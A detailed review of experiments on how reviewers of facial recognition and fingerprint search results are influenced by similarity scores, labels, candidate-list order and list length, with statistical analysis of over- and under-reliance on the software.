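|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Similarity ratings rose with the displayed scores, and the rise was statistically significant both from 84 to 90 and from 90 to 98. Choices did not follow the scores, with 38 people picking the man marked 98, 35 the man marked 90 and 37 the man marked 84. With only 110 choices, the study could have missed a modest effect, since the true share for the top score could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 43 per cent. But that share should have been nearly half if everyone had picked the face they rated highest, assuming that the three ratings varied independently with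 the averages and spreads that Stewart and Kukucka report.

This result is hard to reconcile with selective accessibility, which predicts that participants' choices would change too. It is easier to explain if the scores influenced participants' ratings more than their impressions of the faces. Perhaps people used the score as a guide when rating how similar two faces were, but relied on their own eyes when choosing whom to accuse.

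The effect is also surprisingly large if people start from the number and adjust. Someone who ignored the faces and converted the scores directly to the seven-point scale would give ratings of 6.9, 6.4 and 6.0, a gap of 0.84 between the highest and the lowest. Someone who gave the score only part of the weight should produce a gap well below 0.84. Participants' average ratings were far lower than the converted scores, yet the gap between them was 1.01. Participants seem to have responded less to the numbers themselves than to which candidate the computer appeared to rate as the best match.

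Stewart and Kukucka had no group that saw the faces without scores, so they cannot say whether a score of 98 raised similarity ratings, a score of 84 lowered them, or both. A rough comparison is possible with their pilot study, in which 91 students rated the same pairs without scores. The three white candidates averaged somewhere between 3.2 and 3.5 in the pilot, and 3.7 when scores were shown. But ratings rose by about as much in the task with biographical details, where nobody saw a score. There is therefore no sign that showing three high scores raised perceived similarity for all three faces, although the pilot participants were different people who rated 21 pairs each.

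A more serious problem, which Stewart and Kukucka do not discuss, is the order of the scores. As they describe the method, the first face on the page always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84, and only the faces changed places. Participants may therefore have rated the first face higher because it came first, just as fingerprint examiners in an earlier study favoured whichever print was at the top of the list. A preference for later faces could also have hidden an effect of the scores on the final choice. The experiment can't separate the effect of score from the effect of position. The other task does not have this problem, because the biographical details moved between positions.

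### A criminal record changes the choice

In the task with biographical details, 43 of the 84 people who picked someone chose the man with previous convictions, about twice as many as chose either of the others. Yet the details influenced ratings less than the scores did. The overall test was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058, when the usual threshold is below 0.05), although the difference between the convicted man and the Coast Guard veteran was significant on its own.

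One possible explanation, which Stewart and Kukucka mention, is that a story persuades people more than a number does. But they also point out that the faces in the two tasks differed in race. About 69 per cent of participants were white. People find it harder to compare faces of another race, and hard comparisons leave more room for bias, so the same criminal record might have had less influence if the candidates had been white.

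Another doubt is that the final question was about who had committed the crime, which is not quite the same as whose face matched. A man on parole for similar crimes is probably more likely to commit a robbery than a Coast Guard veteran, whatever they look like, so a participant who was unsure about the faces had some reason to choose him. Stewart and Kukucka argue that a reviewer's opinion has no value if it is based on such information, because the people who receive it will assume it is a judgement about the faces and may count the same evidence twice. That is a good reason to keep the record away from the reviewer, but it does not show that the record made the faces look more alike.

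Stewart and Kukucka cite earlier work in which a belief did change similarity ratings. In Bressan and Dal Martello's study, people rated an adult and a child in photographs as more alike if they believed the two were related. This belief affected the ratings more than actual kinship did. Charman and colleagues had mock investigators compare four suspects with a computerised picture of the culprit. The investigators gave the highest rating to whichever suspect two eyewitnesses had supposedly identified. As with labels, however, a higher rating could come from a change in what people saw or only in what they reported.

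Twenty-two participants in Stewart and Kukucka's study accused a man who had been in prison at the time of the robbery, so they can't have read very closely. The researchers suspect that these participants noticed the prison sentence but missed the dates. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who made two or more mistakes on a six-statement attention check, but kept everyone because the rule would have excluded 128 of the 149 participants. Inattention usually weakens an effect, so keeping inattentive participants may have made the influence of the details look smaller than it was.

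Another reason Stewart and Kukucka expect a greater influence in practice is that a real search returns much closer lookalikes. However, their participants saw each kind of information only once. In the published reviews, a referee objected that participants therefore had no chance to learn, as a professional would, how reliable the scores were. All the candidates were innocent, so every choice was an error and we can't tell whether people who followed a real score would have found a guilty man more often.

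### Real scores compared with bare labels

Mueller and colleagues used the real output of an accurate system. Volunteers living in London compared 160 pairs of male faces, 16 of which showed two different people. They rated each pair from 1 ("definitely different") to 6 ("definitely same") without help, then rated it again with the system's output displayed. In the first experiment, 54 people saw the similarity score, with the threshold at 0.5. In the second, 56 other people saw only "match" or "mismatch". The researchers told both groups that about 10 per cent of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been more than 99.9 per cent accurate on earlier tests. The system made no errors on these pairs.

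Sensitivity, the ability to tell the faces apart, rose by about the same amount whether people saw the score or only the label. Nobody got every pair right, though anyone could have by copying the system's answers.

People who saw labels had a lower criterion than those who saw scores, meaning they were more willing to answer "same", and so they missed more mismatches. According to Mueller and colleagues, this happened because the long run of "match" labels led people to expect a match, whereas seeing a score of 0.55 reminded people that some matches were uncertain. The label group's criterion fell early and stayed low, while the score group's fell more slowly.

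But the gap between the groups was about as large in people's first ratings as in their second. People gave their first rating of each pair before seeing any output for it, so the label on the screen can't have caused the gap directly. Either people carried over a habit from earlier pairs, as Mueller and colleagues believe, or the groups differed from the start. They could have differed because the researchers ran separate experiments, one after the other, and did not randomly assign volunteers between them.

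A third group helps a little. Mueller and colleagues asked 111 other Londoners to judge the same pairs and told them nothing about a computer. Their criterion lay between those of the other two groups. It did not differ significantly from that of the label group before help, but the score group was significantly more cautious. So it may be that the scores made people more careful, and not that the labels made them careless. (The third group had already rated every pair for similarity, so their task was not quite the same.)

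More caution is not always better. When nine pairs in ten show the same person, a reviewer who wants as many correct answers as possible should lean heavily towards answering "same". By the formula −ln(odds)/d′, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 should set the criterion at about −1.5. A more cautious criterion is preferable only if wrongly accepting a mismatch does more harm than wrongly rejecting a match, as it may when officers stop an innocent person as a result.

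The scores had a clearer effect on confidence. Mueller and colleagues divided each change in rating by the largest change possible in that direction:

- upwards: (second rating − first rating) / (6 − first rating)
- downwards: (second rating − first rating) / (first rating − 1)

A move from 4 to 5 counts as 0.5, because the person could have gone up by two, while a move from 5 to 6 counts as 1. People in the score group became much more confident about same-person pairs with high scores and mismatches with low scores, but changed their ratings far less for pairs near the threshold. The correlation between score and change was 0.68 for same-person pairs and 0.63 for mismatches. Both correlations were close to zero in the label group, since those participants couldn't tell which verdicts were close calls.

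Mueller and colleagues describe the label group as relatively overconfident on the pairs about which the system was least certain. This would be dangerous with a system that makes mistakes, because mistakes tend to occur near the threshold. But the system made no errors on this set of faces, so the people who fully trusted its uncertain verdicts were right to do so. The experiment shows that people can use a score to decide how much to rely on the system, but it could not test whether this helps them catch errors.

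### Scores from systems that make mistakes

Two research teams have tried scores from FaceNet, a less accurate algorithm that anyone can download. FaceNet measures the distance between two faces, so a higher score means they are less alike.

*Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (Ng, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, begins with a pilot study of 32 students. All compared 40 difficult pairs of faces, and one group also saw FaceNet's dissimilarity scores. The algorithm did poorly on these faces. It would have scored a different-person pair as more dissimilar than a same-person pair only 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

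That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9, which happens to be about what the students managed without help, going by the group's average answers. If two sources of evidence make independent errors, the best way of combining them gives

d′ (combined) = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

or about 1.3 here. The scores therefore contained enough information to improve the students' judgement, at least if people and algorithm did not stumble over the same pairs. Instead, the group with scores did worse. It answered correctly on 60 per cent of different-person pairs and 65 per cent of same-person pairs, compared with 68 and 68 per cent in the group without. These averages imply a d′ of only about 0.6.

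Ng reports that the fall in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.024), but the test seems to treat the 32 students as 64 separate observations. If each student's d′ was counted twice, the correct p-value would be about 0.12, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that the scores did not help. Ng suggests that the students, who had only brief instructions, may not have understood how to use the scores. The scale probably added to the difficulty, because a higher number meant the faces were less alike.

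In a later experiment, 36 people saw a label for every pair and a dissimilarity score in half of the trials. The score made no detectable difference to accuracy. On same-person pairs with a correct label, accuracy was 85 per cent with or without the score. When the label wrongly read "different", accuracy fell to 55 per cent with the score and 57 per cent without it. The score also did not change participants' ratings of how much they trusted each piece of advice.

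Ng had hoped that the extra information would help people recognise bad advice, but the scores tended to support the wrong "different" labels. Those labels went to the same-person pairs that FaceNet had rated least alike, so their scores were high, indicating dissimilarity. Because the label and score came from the same algorithm, the score was not an independent check on the label.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, ran a larger version of this comparison with 75 people in Germany. Participants judged 160 pairs, half with a label alone and half with a label and a similarity percentage. The researchers calculated the percentage by subtracting FaceNet's distance from 1, so a distance of 0.75 became "25% similar". Six labels in each half were wrong.

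Accuracy was 1.13 percentage points higher when participants saw the percentage, a small but statistically significant gain. All of it came from pairs with a correct label. When the label was wrong, participants did slightly worse with the percentage, though that difference could be due to chance. They also answered "definitely" more often when they could see a percentage. These participants seem to have treated the number mainly as extra support for the label, and they followed the system more overall.

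Mueller and colleagues did not find this, perhaps partly because of the scale. Their participants had learnt the threshold at the start. On Kokje and colleagues' scale, a pair needed at least 60 per cent similarity to count as a match, because FaceNet's cut-off is a distance of 0.40. A pair with 57 per cent was a close call labelled "mismatch", but only someone who knew the cut-off could tell that it was close. Mueller's score group also had no separate label to follow.

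Other comparisons have found little or no benefit from showing scores. Carragher and Hancock found that adding similarity values to a simulated system's labels did not improve accuracy further. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) found no significant overall effect of percentages in lists of 50 faces.

### Arbitrary and informative numbers

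Stewart and Kukucka conclude that the most cautious course is to hide scores from reviewers, while Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing them. They disagree largely because their studies used different kinds of scores. Any influence from a random score makes a judgement worse, but a reviewer who ignored a score from an accurate system would make more mistakes.

Stewart and Kukucka's participants could not have known whether the system was good. They read that the numbers measured similarity and rated the faces accordingly, as a sensible person might with a good system. Their ratings are evidence that people use a score when they have one. To show that people use it too much, researchers would have to compare the weight people give the score with its actual reliability.

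An informative score can help a reviewer judge which match labels to doubt. Suppose a system labels 100 pairs as matches. Eighty have scores far above the threshold, and 79 of those are correct. The other 20 have scores close to it, and 15 of those are correct. A reviewer who sees only the label should treat every match as 94 per cent likely to be right. A reviewer who also sees the score can accept the first group almost without question and concentrate on the other 20, where one in four is wrong. Participants in Mueller and colleagues' study adjusted their confidence in roughly this way, but they had an explanation of the scale and 160 pairs to practise on.

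The score can also give a reviewer information he would not get from looking at the faces. In Mueller and colleagues' third group, the average similarity ratings for same-person pairs had a correlation of only 0.54 with the system's scores, while ratings from different groups of people agreed closely with one another. A second person would therefore mostly repeat the first person's impression, but the software partly measures something other than the similarity people perceive.

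When the culprit is not on the candidate list, real scores are no more help in choosing a candidate than Stewart and Kukucka's random ones. A man with a score of 98 may really look more like the probe than a man with 84, but both are innocent. A reviewer needs to judge whether the highest score is high enough to suggest that the culprit is on the list at all, and can't do that by comparing the candidates with each other.

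## How the order and length of a candidate list affect the choice

A reviewer with a candidate list has to decide whether it includes the person in the probe image and, if so, which face matches, while a reviewer comparing a single pair only has to decide whether both faces belong to the same person. The candidates also look alike, because the software picked them for their resemblance to the same image. Even without scores, the reviewer can see from their order which face the software rated highest. Seeing a page of "candidates" may also lead him to think that one of them is right, although many systems fill the page whether or not the person is in the gallery.

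People tend to choose someone from a candidate list. In the three-face experiment in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, every candidate was innocent, but 74 per cent of participants picked someone when the faces came with scores, and 57 per cent when they came with biographical details. Police rely heavily on this choice. American police guidelines quoted in *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) call the review of the returned images "arguably the most important" step.

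### Why a list is harder than a pair

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much difficulty the extra faces add. Suppose the strangers on a list all give impressions of likeness from one bell curve, while the true match gives an impression from a second curve, higher by d′. If the reviewer picks the face with the strongest impression, his chance of picking the true match from a list of n faces is

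P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

The first term, φ(x − d′), describes how likely the true match is to give an impression of strength x. The second, Φ(x)^(n−1), is the chance that all the other faces give weaker ones. The integral adds up the product over every possible x. An observer with a d′ of 1.5, who can get 77 per cent of single pairs right, would do as follows:

| Faces on the list | Chance that the true match looks most similar |
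|---|---|
| 2 | 86% |
| 8 | 55% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 25% |
| 100 | 18% |

In a real ranked list, the faces further down resemble the probe less, so accuracy should fall more slowly than this as the list gets longer.

The reviewer also has to allow for lists that don't contain the person. Suppose he picks the best face only if it looks at least as similar to the probe as a typical true match does. With eight faces, he would correctly reject about 58 per cent of the lists without the person and pick the right face from about 43 per cent of the lists that contain the person. If half the lists contain the person, he would be right about half the time. Changing the cut-off could raise that to about 56 per cent at most. He is as good at comparing two faces as before, but with eight faces on the list, it is more likely that a stranger will look similar enough to be picked.

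### Students, passport officers and examiners

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists like those the Australian Passport Office uses to detect fraud. When someone applies for a passport, software searches for existing passports that show the same face under another name. For each applicant, the researchers searched more than a million passport photographs and kept the eight highest-scoring photographs of other people. In half the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring of these with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They also shuffled the faces, so a face's position did not indicate its rank.

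In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists with no time limit per list. They were right on 45 per cent of lists for adult applicants, 41 per cent for adolescents and young adults, and 39 per cent for children. The second experiment compared untrained people with two groups of passport staff. Everyone judged 180 lists and had 18 seconds for each.

| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly | Errors |
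|---|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Passport reviewers | 24 | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% | 30.9% |

Someone who answered "not here" every time would have missed every fraud but still scored 50 per cent, slightly more than the passport reviewers. The reviewers had worked at the passport office for an average of eight years, and staff who use the system check about 60 lists a day. Accuracy did not rise with length of service in either staff group. Individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent.

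The examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was on the list, they overlooked him about as often as everyone else did. White and colleagues suggest that examiners may be especially good at detecting differences between faces. Training, feedback or natural ability could explain this, but seven examiners are too few to tell which.

These error rates don't reliably predict how officers perform at work. In *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (Route Fifty, 2018), one of the study's researchers reports that the average person chose the wrong face 40 per cent of the time. A passport officer with that error rate who reviewed 60 lists a day would wrongly suspect about 24 applicants. Officers presumably demand a closer likeness when a real applicant is involved, and overlook more frauds as a result. Real matches are also much rarer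 at work, since White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 applications is fraudulent, whereas half of their test lists contained a match. They propose halving the software's benchmark accuracy to estimate the combined accuracy of software and reviewer, but that calculation only fits conditions like those of the test.

### Better software finds closer look-alikes

In an earlier experiment by Vicki Bruce and colleagues, people made errors on about 30 per cent of lists of ten faces. Researchers had chosen those faces from a much smaller collection than the one used in the passport test, and the photographs of the target were taken only minutes apart. In the passport test, the two photographs of an adult applicant were taken almost ten years apart on average. This longer gap could explain why people failed to recognise applicants who were on the list, but not why they picked strangers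 from lists without them. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the software, which had searched more than a million faces for the most confusing ones.

A comparison by ethnicity also suggests that the size of the gallery affects accuracy. People usually make more errors with faces of another ethnicity, but participants in the passport test were right more often for non-white applicants (52.3 per cent) than for white applicants (48.1 per cent). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more white faces to pick close look-alikes from. The researchers had not planned this comparison and offer the explanation only as a possibility.

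More accurate software can make the reviewer's job harder too. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Clothier and colleagues that compared lists from older and newer algorithms. The newer algorithms filled the lists with closer look-alikes. Reviewers then picked the right person less often when he was on the list and rejected the list less often when he wasn't. Worse software would leave the right person off the list more often, so these results don't mean that police should prefer it. But some of the software's gain in accuracy is lost when a reviewer makes the decision.

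Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, found a similar pattern with single pairs. They took pairs of strangers that four commercial algorithms would wrongly accept, and sorted them by the strictest threshold each pair could pass. The bands ranged from thresholds that would accept between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers to those that would accept between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The 801 untrained volunteers saw no scores or verdicts, but they were less likely to spot the false matches that had passed stricter thresholds. Their performance also depended on which algorithm had supplied the pairs, although all four were about equally accurate.

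An innocent person at the top of a candidate list is therefore likely to be the hardest to reject. Even if reviewers ignored the order, their mistaken identifications would probably cluster near the top. To show that the order itself affects reviewers, researchers have to test the same face or fingerprint at different positions in the list.

### Longer lists

In *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) varied the length of the candidate list. According to Argueta and colleagues, one of the study's experiments compared lists of 10, 50 and 100 images, with Australian government staff who worked as face examiners. Lists of 100 images led to more false choices and fewer correct ones, and made reviewers slower and less confident. These effects held for both experienced and inexperienced reviewers.

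Heyer and colleagues found that people made their accurate decisions quickly and tended to guess when they searched the list without success. Easy matches take less time to find, so this doesn't necessarily mean that deciding faster improves accuracy. But it suggests that a face someone picks after going through the whole list is weaker evidence than one they recognise at once. By the hundredth image, they have seen many partial resemblances and may settle for the best one.

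Police have used much longer lists than these. Argueta and colleagues note that in the case of Robert Williams, who was wrongly arrested in Michigan, the state police examiner selected the ninth of 243 candidates. With good photographs, such a low rank would be a strong reason to doubt the match, because the right person nearly always came first in the National Physical Laboratory's tests. With a poor surveillance image, the right person can easily rank lower. A longer list therefore helps most with poor images, which are also the hardest for people to compare.

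The order of a candidate list can sometimes help a reviewer judge whether the top candidate is the person in the probe image. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) considers galleries with several photographs of each person. The top candidate's other photographs should also rank near the top if he is the man in the probe image, and lower if he came first only because of a similar beard, expression or lighting. The researchers searched for each person both with and without his photographs in the gallery. When the probe was of mugshot quality and the top two results were photographs of the same man, the person searched for was in the gallery about 85 per cent of the time. The figure would be lower in a real investigation if most of the people police search for are not in the gallery.

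### Moving the matching fingerprint

The most direct test of how list order affects the choice used fingerprints. Police computers compare a mark from a crime scene with stored prints and return a ranked list with scores, much as a facial recognition search does. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, a report to the US Department of Justice, Dror and Wertheim (2011) put altered lists into the normal workload of 23 qualified fingerprint examiners, who did not know they were taking part in a study.

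In the first experiment, each examiner received lists for 160 marks of medium or low quality. Half the lists had 10 candidates and half had 20. About half of all the lists contained the matching print, which the researchers placed at the top, just below the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. Different examiners saw the same matching print in different positions. Examiners had to compare every candidate with the mark and record an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result, for a total of 55,200 comparisons.

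The examiners failed to identify the matching print in 502 of 1,832 comparisons, or 27.4 per cent. Overall, the print's position in the list made no significant difference to how often they missed it. They missed 26.2 per cent of matching prints at the top of the list, 28.3 per cent just below the top, 31.3 per cent towards the bottom and 26.3 per cent at the very bottom.

Fingerprint examiners spent longer on the matching print when it was at the top of the list, and quick comparisons led to more errors. The effect of position depended on comparison time. In quick comparisons, examiners were more likely to miss a matching print lower on the list than one at the top. Dror and Wertheim conclude that examiners give lower candidates less time and therefore miss more matches, but they leave open why.

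That is plausible, but the experiment did not control how long anyone looked. An examiner who works down the list also first sees the mark when comparing it with the top candidate, and may spend part of the extra time studying the mark. The effect did not reappear in the third experiment, which changed both the order and the scores. There, the position of the matching print had no significant effect on misses (p = 0.88) or comparison times (p = 0.30).

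False identifications were rare in the first experiment. The examiners made 49, mostly of candidates in the top two positions. On lists of 10, the odds of a false identification fell by about a third with each step down the list. In 37 of the 49 cases, the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list, which may have been a clicking error, but the other 12 were also concentrated near the top.

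Some of these errors occurred on lists where the true match was further down. This does not prove that position, rather than similarity, was responsible. Dror and Wertheim say it does, arguing that similarity would have caused such errors only on lists without the match. But the wrong prints were still in order of similarity, so the top one was the closest look-alike. An examiner who fails to recognise the true match in a poor-quality mark could accept that look-alike wherever it appears.

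The second experiment is better evidence, because the researchers put the prints on some lists in random order. The examiners made 31 false identifications, again mostly of prints near the top. On lists of 10, these errors were more common when the order was random than when it was genuine, as would be expected if examiners accept a print more readily because it is ranked high. But the researchers combined random and genuine lists when they analysed position, and 31 errors are too few for a firm conclusion.

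Random order also made examiners more likely to miss the matching print. Some reliance on rank can be useful because most correct matches in fingerprint searches are the top candidate, so an examiner who concentrates on the top of the list will usually find the match and save time. Shuffling the list would remove the bias, but it would also remove this guidance.

The effect of the scores is less clear. Dror and Wertheim report in their abstract that the scores of matching prints did not affect the examiners, and spreading the scores further apart had no significant overall effect on misses. But in the second experiment, examiners missed fewer matching prints when the scores were higher. In the third, they spent longer on candidates with higher scores. In the random lists, a print's score changed with its position, so either could have caused the second result.

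Two features of the study probably made the effects smaller than they would be in a face search. The prints came from a database of only about 3,000 people, which contains far fewer very similar prints than a national one. The examiners also had to compare every candidate, whereas some police departments let examiners stop at the first identification. An examiner who stopped at a false match near the top would never look at the true match below it.

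### Fifty faces in three layouts

Naser and colleagues tested candidate lists like those from SARI, the Italian police's facial recognition system. It searches more than 10 million images and always returns 50 faces in order of similarity, each with a percentage. The operator can view four or eight at a time and click on any face to see it beside the probe.

In the experiment, 180 untrained people studied a target face for five seconds and then looked for it in a list of 50 faces. Each person did this ten times, and the target was on five of the lists. The researchers divided participants into nine groups of 20, one for each combination of three layouts and three percentage conditions. Participants saw the faces in a grid (the "simultaneous" layout), four at a time, or one at a time. They saw no percentages, percentages with an explanation, or percentages with an instruction to ignore them.

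People who used the grid were right on 67 per cent of lists, compared with 57 per cent for those who saw one face at a time and 56 per cent for those who saw four at a time. The match percentages had no significant overall effect on accuracy (p = 0.22). The table shows how often people wrongly picked someone when the target was not on the list.

| Layout | No percentages | Percentages shown | Percentages shown, with instruction to ignore them |
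|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 31% | 30% | 22% |
| Four at a time | 39% | 41% | 46% |
| One at a time | 24% | 44% | 52% |

When people saw one face at a time, false choices rose from 24 per cent without percentages to 52 per cent among those who were supposed to ignore them. This gap of 28 points has a margin of error of only about 14, but it is the most striking of many comparisons one could pick from the table. The test of whether percentages had different effects in different layouts was not significant (p = 0.08). With only 20 people in each group, the study can neither establish nor rule out that the effect of percentages depends on the layout.

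The same uncertainty affects the main finding about layout. Among people who saw no percentages, overall accuracy was 65 per cent with the grid, 63 per cent with four faces and 65 per cent with one. The grid's advantage came almost entirely from the groups that saw percentages. Perhaps the grid is better in general, and its advantage failed to appear in the other groups by chance. Or percentages may reduce accuracy when people see only a few faces at once, and the grid may prevent this by letting them compare several percentages. If the second explanation is right, a police force that hides the percentages would have no reason to expect a benefit from the grid.

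Naser and colleagues go further, claiming that the results provide a new standard for designing such systems and that telling operators to ignore percentages is "psychologically untenable". When participants saw one face at a time, those told to ignore the percentages opened about 47 side-by-side comparisons on average, compared with 27 for those who saw no percentages. People who made more comparisons tended to be less accurate, and the researchers suggest that the instruction led to a worse strategy. But the correlation was weak (−0.18), and people who find a list difficult are likely to make more comparisons anyway.

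The task also differed from police work, where an operator can keep the probe image in view. Participants had to remember the target while they looked through the list, and saw it again only when they clicked on a face. The "simultaneous" layout showed only six or eight of the 50 faces at a time. Because the list was always in order of similarity, the experiment can't show how much the ranking influenced people.

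### Candidate lists and eyewitness line-ups

The idea that layout might matter comes from research on eyewitnesses. Witnesses who see all the faces in a line-up together may pick whoever looks most like the culprit, even if the resemblance is weak. Psychologists call this relative judgement. In 1985, Rod Lindsay and Gary Wells found that showing the faces one at a time greatly reduced false identifications, with little loss of correct ones. A later meta-analysis found that this reduced both correct and false identifications, which suggests that witnesses had simply become more cautious.

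Naser and colleagues found the opposite, with participants making fewer false choices from the grid. They warn in their introduction that a grid may encourage relative judgement, but in their discussion they credit the grid with reducing it. They suggest that comparing faces may differ from remembering them, but their participants had to do some of both.

Experiments without a memory task also give inconsistent results. Naser and colleagues summarise two sets by Ahmed Megreya and Mike Burton. In one, people made false choices from 23 per cent of ten-face lists that did not include the target, and on 22 per cent of trials with a single wrong face. In the other, the figures were 37 and 15 per cent. If people had accepted each of ten unrelated faces at that 15 per cent rate, they would have found at least one match on about 80 per cent of lists. People evidently demand a closer likeness when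 they have more faces to choose from, but in the second set this did not prevent false choices from rising.

Mistaken choices are also easier to detect in a line-up than in a candidate list. An American photo line-up usually contains one suspect and five "fillers", people whom the police know to be innocent. Suppose the suspect is innocent too, and 40 out of 100 witnesses pick someone. If the line-up is fair, about 7 pick the suspect and about 33 pick a filler, and the police know that those 33 are wrong. If reviewers pick someone from 40 out of 100 target-absent candidate lists, they give the police 40 innocent suspects. The choices themselves don't reveal these errors, because the lists contain nobody whom the police have already ruled out.

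The suspect in a line-up should also be there for a reason other than his looks. Argueta and colleagues cite guidelines from American psychologists under which police should have evidence that a person committed the crime before they show him to a witness. People are on a candidate list only because they resemble the probe. A strong resemblance is therefore weaker evidence against a candidate than against a suspect whom police found through other evidence, whether a reviewer or a witness notices it.

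## When reviewers follow the system too much, and when too little

Labels, scores and rankings can all influence reviewers. We need to know how much the system's output should change a reviewer's mind to judge whether they follow it too much or too little.

### How much weight a score deserves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, provides a benchmark. It is simplest when written with the logarithms of odds:

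log odds after = log odds before + weight of the score + weight of the faces, given the score

The weight of the score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among correct alerts to its frequency among false ones. The weight of the faces is calculated in a similar way from the reviewer's own impression, but only among alerts with the same score.

Suppose half of a system's alerts are correct, so the odds that a given alert is correct start at 1 to 1, and their logarithm is 0. An alert arrives with a score of 0.95, which is four times as common among correct alerts as among false ones, so the score has a weight of ln 4, or 1.39. The operator compares the faces and thinks they show the same man. Among alerts with this score, he thinks so for 70 per cent of the correct ones and 50 per cent of the false ones, so his judgement has a weight of ln (70/50), or 0.34. The total is 1.72, which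 means odds of 5.6 to 1, or an 85 per cent chance that the alert is correct. If he had thought the faces differed, his judgement would have had a weight of ln (30/50), or −0.51, and the alert would still have had a 71 per cent chance of being correct.

The operator can go wrong in three ways. He can give the score too much weight, for instance by reading 0.95 as a 95 per cent chance of a match, or odds of 19 to 1. He can ignore the score. He can also count the same likeness twice, since he and the software may both be responding to the same heavy brow and narrow chin, in which case his impression adds little to the score. Suppose he answers "same" for 70 per cent of true matches, 20 per cent of strangers picked at random and 50 per cent of high-scoring strangers. When he answers "same" to a high-scoring face, he should multiply the odds of a match by 70/50, or 1.4. If he assumes that his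 eye is as reliable with high-scoring strangers as with random ones, he will multiply them by 70/20, or 3.5.

| What the operator does | Chance he gives the alert if he thinks the faces match | Chance he gives it if he thinks they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs both correctly | 85% | 71% |
| Reads 0.95 as a 95% chance | 96% | 92% |
| Ignores the score | 58% | 38% |
| Counts the likeness twice | 93% | 60% |

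Counting the likeness twice makes reviewers too sure when they agree with the system and too ready to overrule it when they disagree. In both cases they overrate their ability to tell look-alikes apart.

The benchmark gives only a probability. An officer deciding whether to act on it also has to weigh the possible errors, since stopping an innocent person may do more harm than missing a match. In the face-matching experiments below, however, participants just had to say whether two faces matched, so overruling a reliable system without strong evidence made them less accurate.

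### Better with help, but worse than the system alone

In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) measured how much an accurate system helps ordinary people. In five experiments, UK residents recruited online judged 84 pairs of faces without help and then 84 more with a line that read "Computer says: same" or "Computer says: different". Half the pairs showed the same person. The researchers asked participants to correct the system when they thought it was wrong, and told most groups exactly how accurate it was.

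The real algorithm behind the labels had judged all 168 pairs correctly, so Carragher and Hancock reversed some of its answers to create errors. In most experiments, they reversed the answers for the pairs that had scored closest to the threshold. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the system and the participants each judged correctly.

| Experiment | Help that participants received | System alone | People alone | People with help |
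|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Label | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 1b | Label and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 2a | Label, accuracy known | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 2b | Label, accuracy not known | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 2a | Label, accuracy known | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 2b | Label, accuracy not known | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | Label, wrong on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
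| 3 | Label, wrong on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

All six groups with an accurate system improved, while control groups who judged the second set without help did not. But no group was as accurate on average as its system. Participants closed between 36 and 50 per cent of the gap between their own accuracy and the system's.

In the first experiment, the system made two errors in 84 pairs, and the average participant made about 14 errors with its help. Even if participants accepted both of the system's errors, they must have overruled about 12 of its 82 correct answers. They had read beforehand that it would be right 97.6 per cent of the time.

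By this benchmark, participants should rarely have disagreed with the system. It was right on 41 of every 42 pairs, so a participant should have overruled it only when the faces favoured the other answer by more than 41 to 1. Under the bell-curve model, someone with the group's average sensitivity (a d′ of 1.67) would see evidence that strong against about 8 per cent of the wrong labels and 0.1 per cent of the correct ones. If their errors were independent of the system's, their accuracy would be 97.7 per cent, compared with 97.6 per cent for the system alone. The average participant's failure to beat the system is therefore unsurprising, but we still need to explain why they did 14 points worse than they would have done by copying it.

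Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed the same data. They compared participants' performance with several statistical models of how a person might combine their own judgement with the system's, ranging from efficient to inefficient. Participants' performance was closest to that of the least efficient models.

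Adding a similarity score might have helped people decide when to defer. In Experiment 1b, participants saw messages such as "0.75 (same)" and knew that the threshold was 0.50. Both of the system's errors had scores close to the threshold, at 0.45 and 0.55. Carragher and Hancock expected accuracy to improve less than with labels alone, because participants might overrule correct answers with scores near the threshold. Instead, accuracy rose by 10.4 points, compared with 8.0 points with labels alone in Experiment 1a. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups took part in separate experiments, so it is weak evidence that the score helped.

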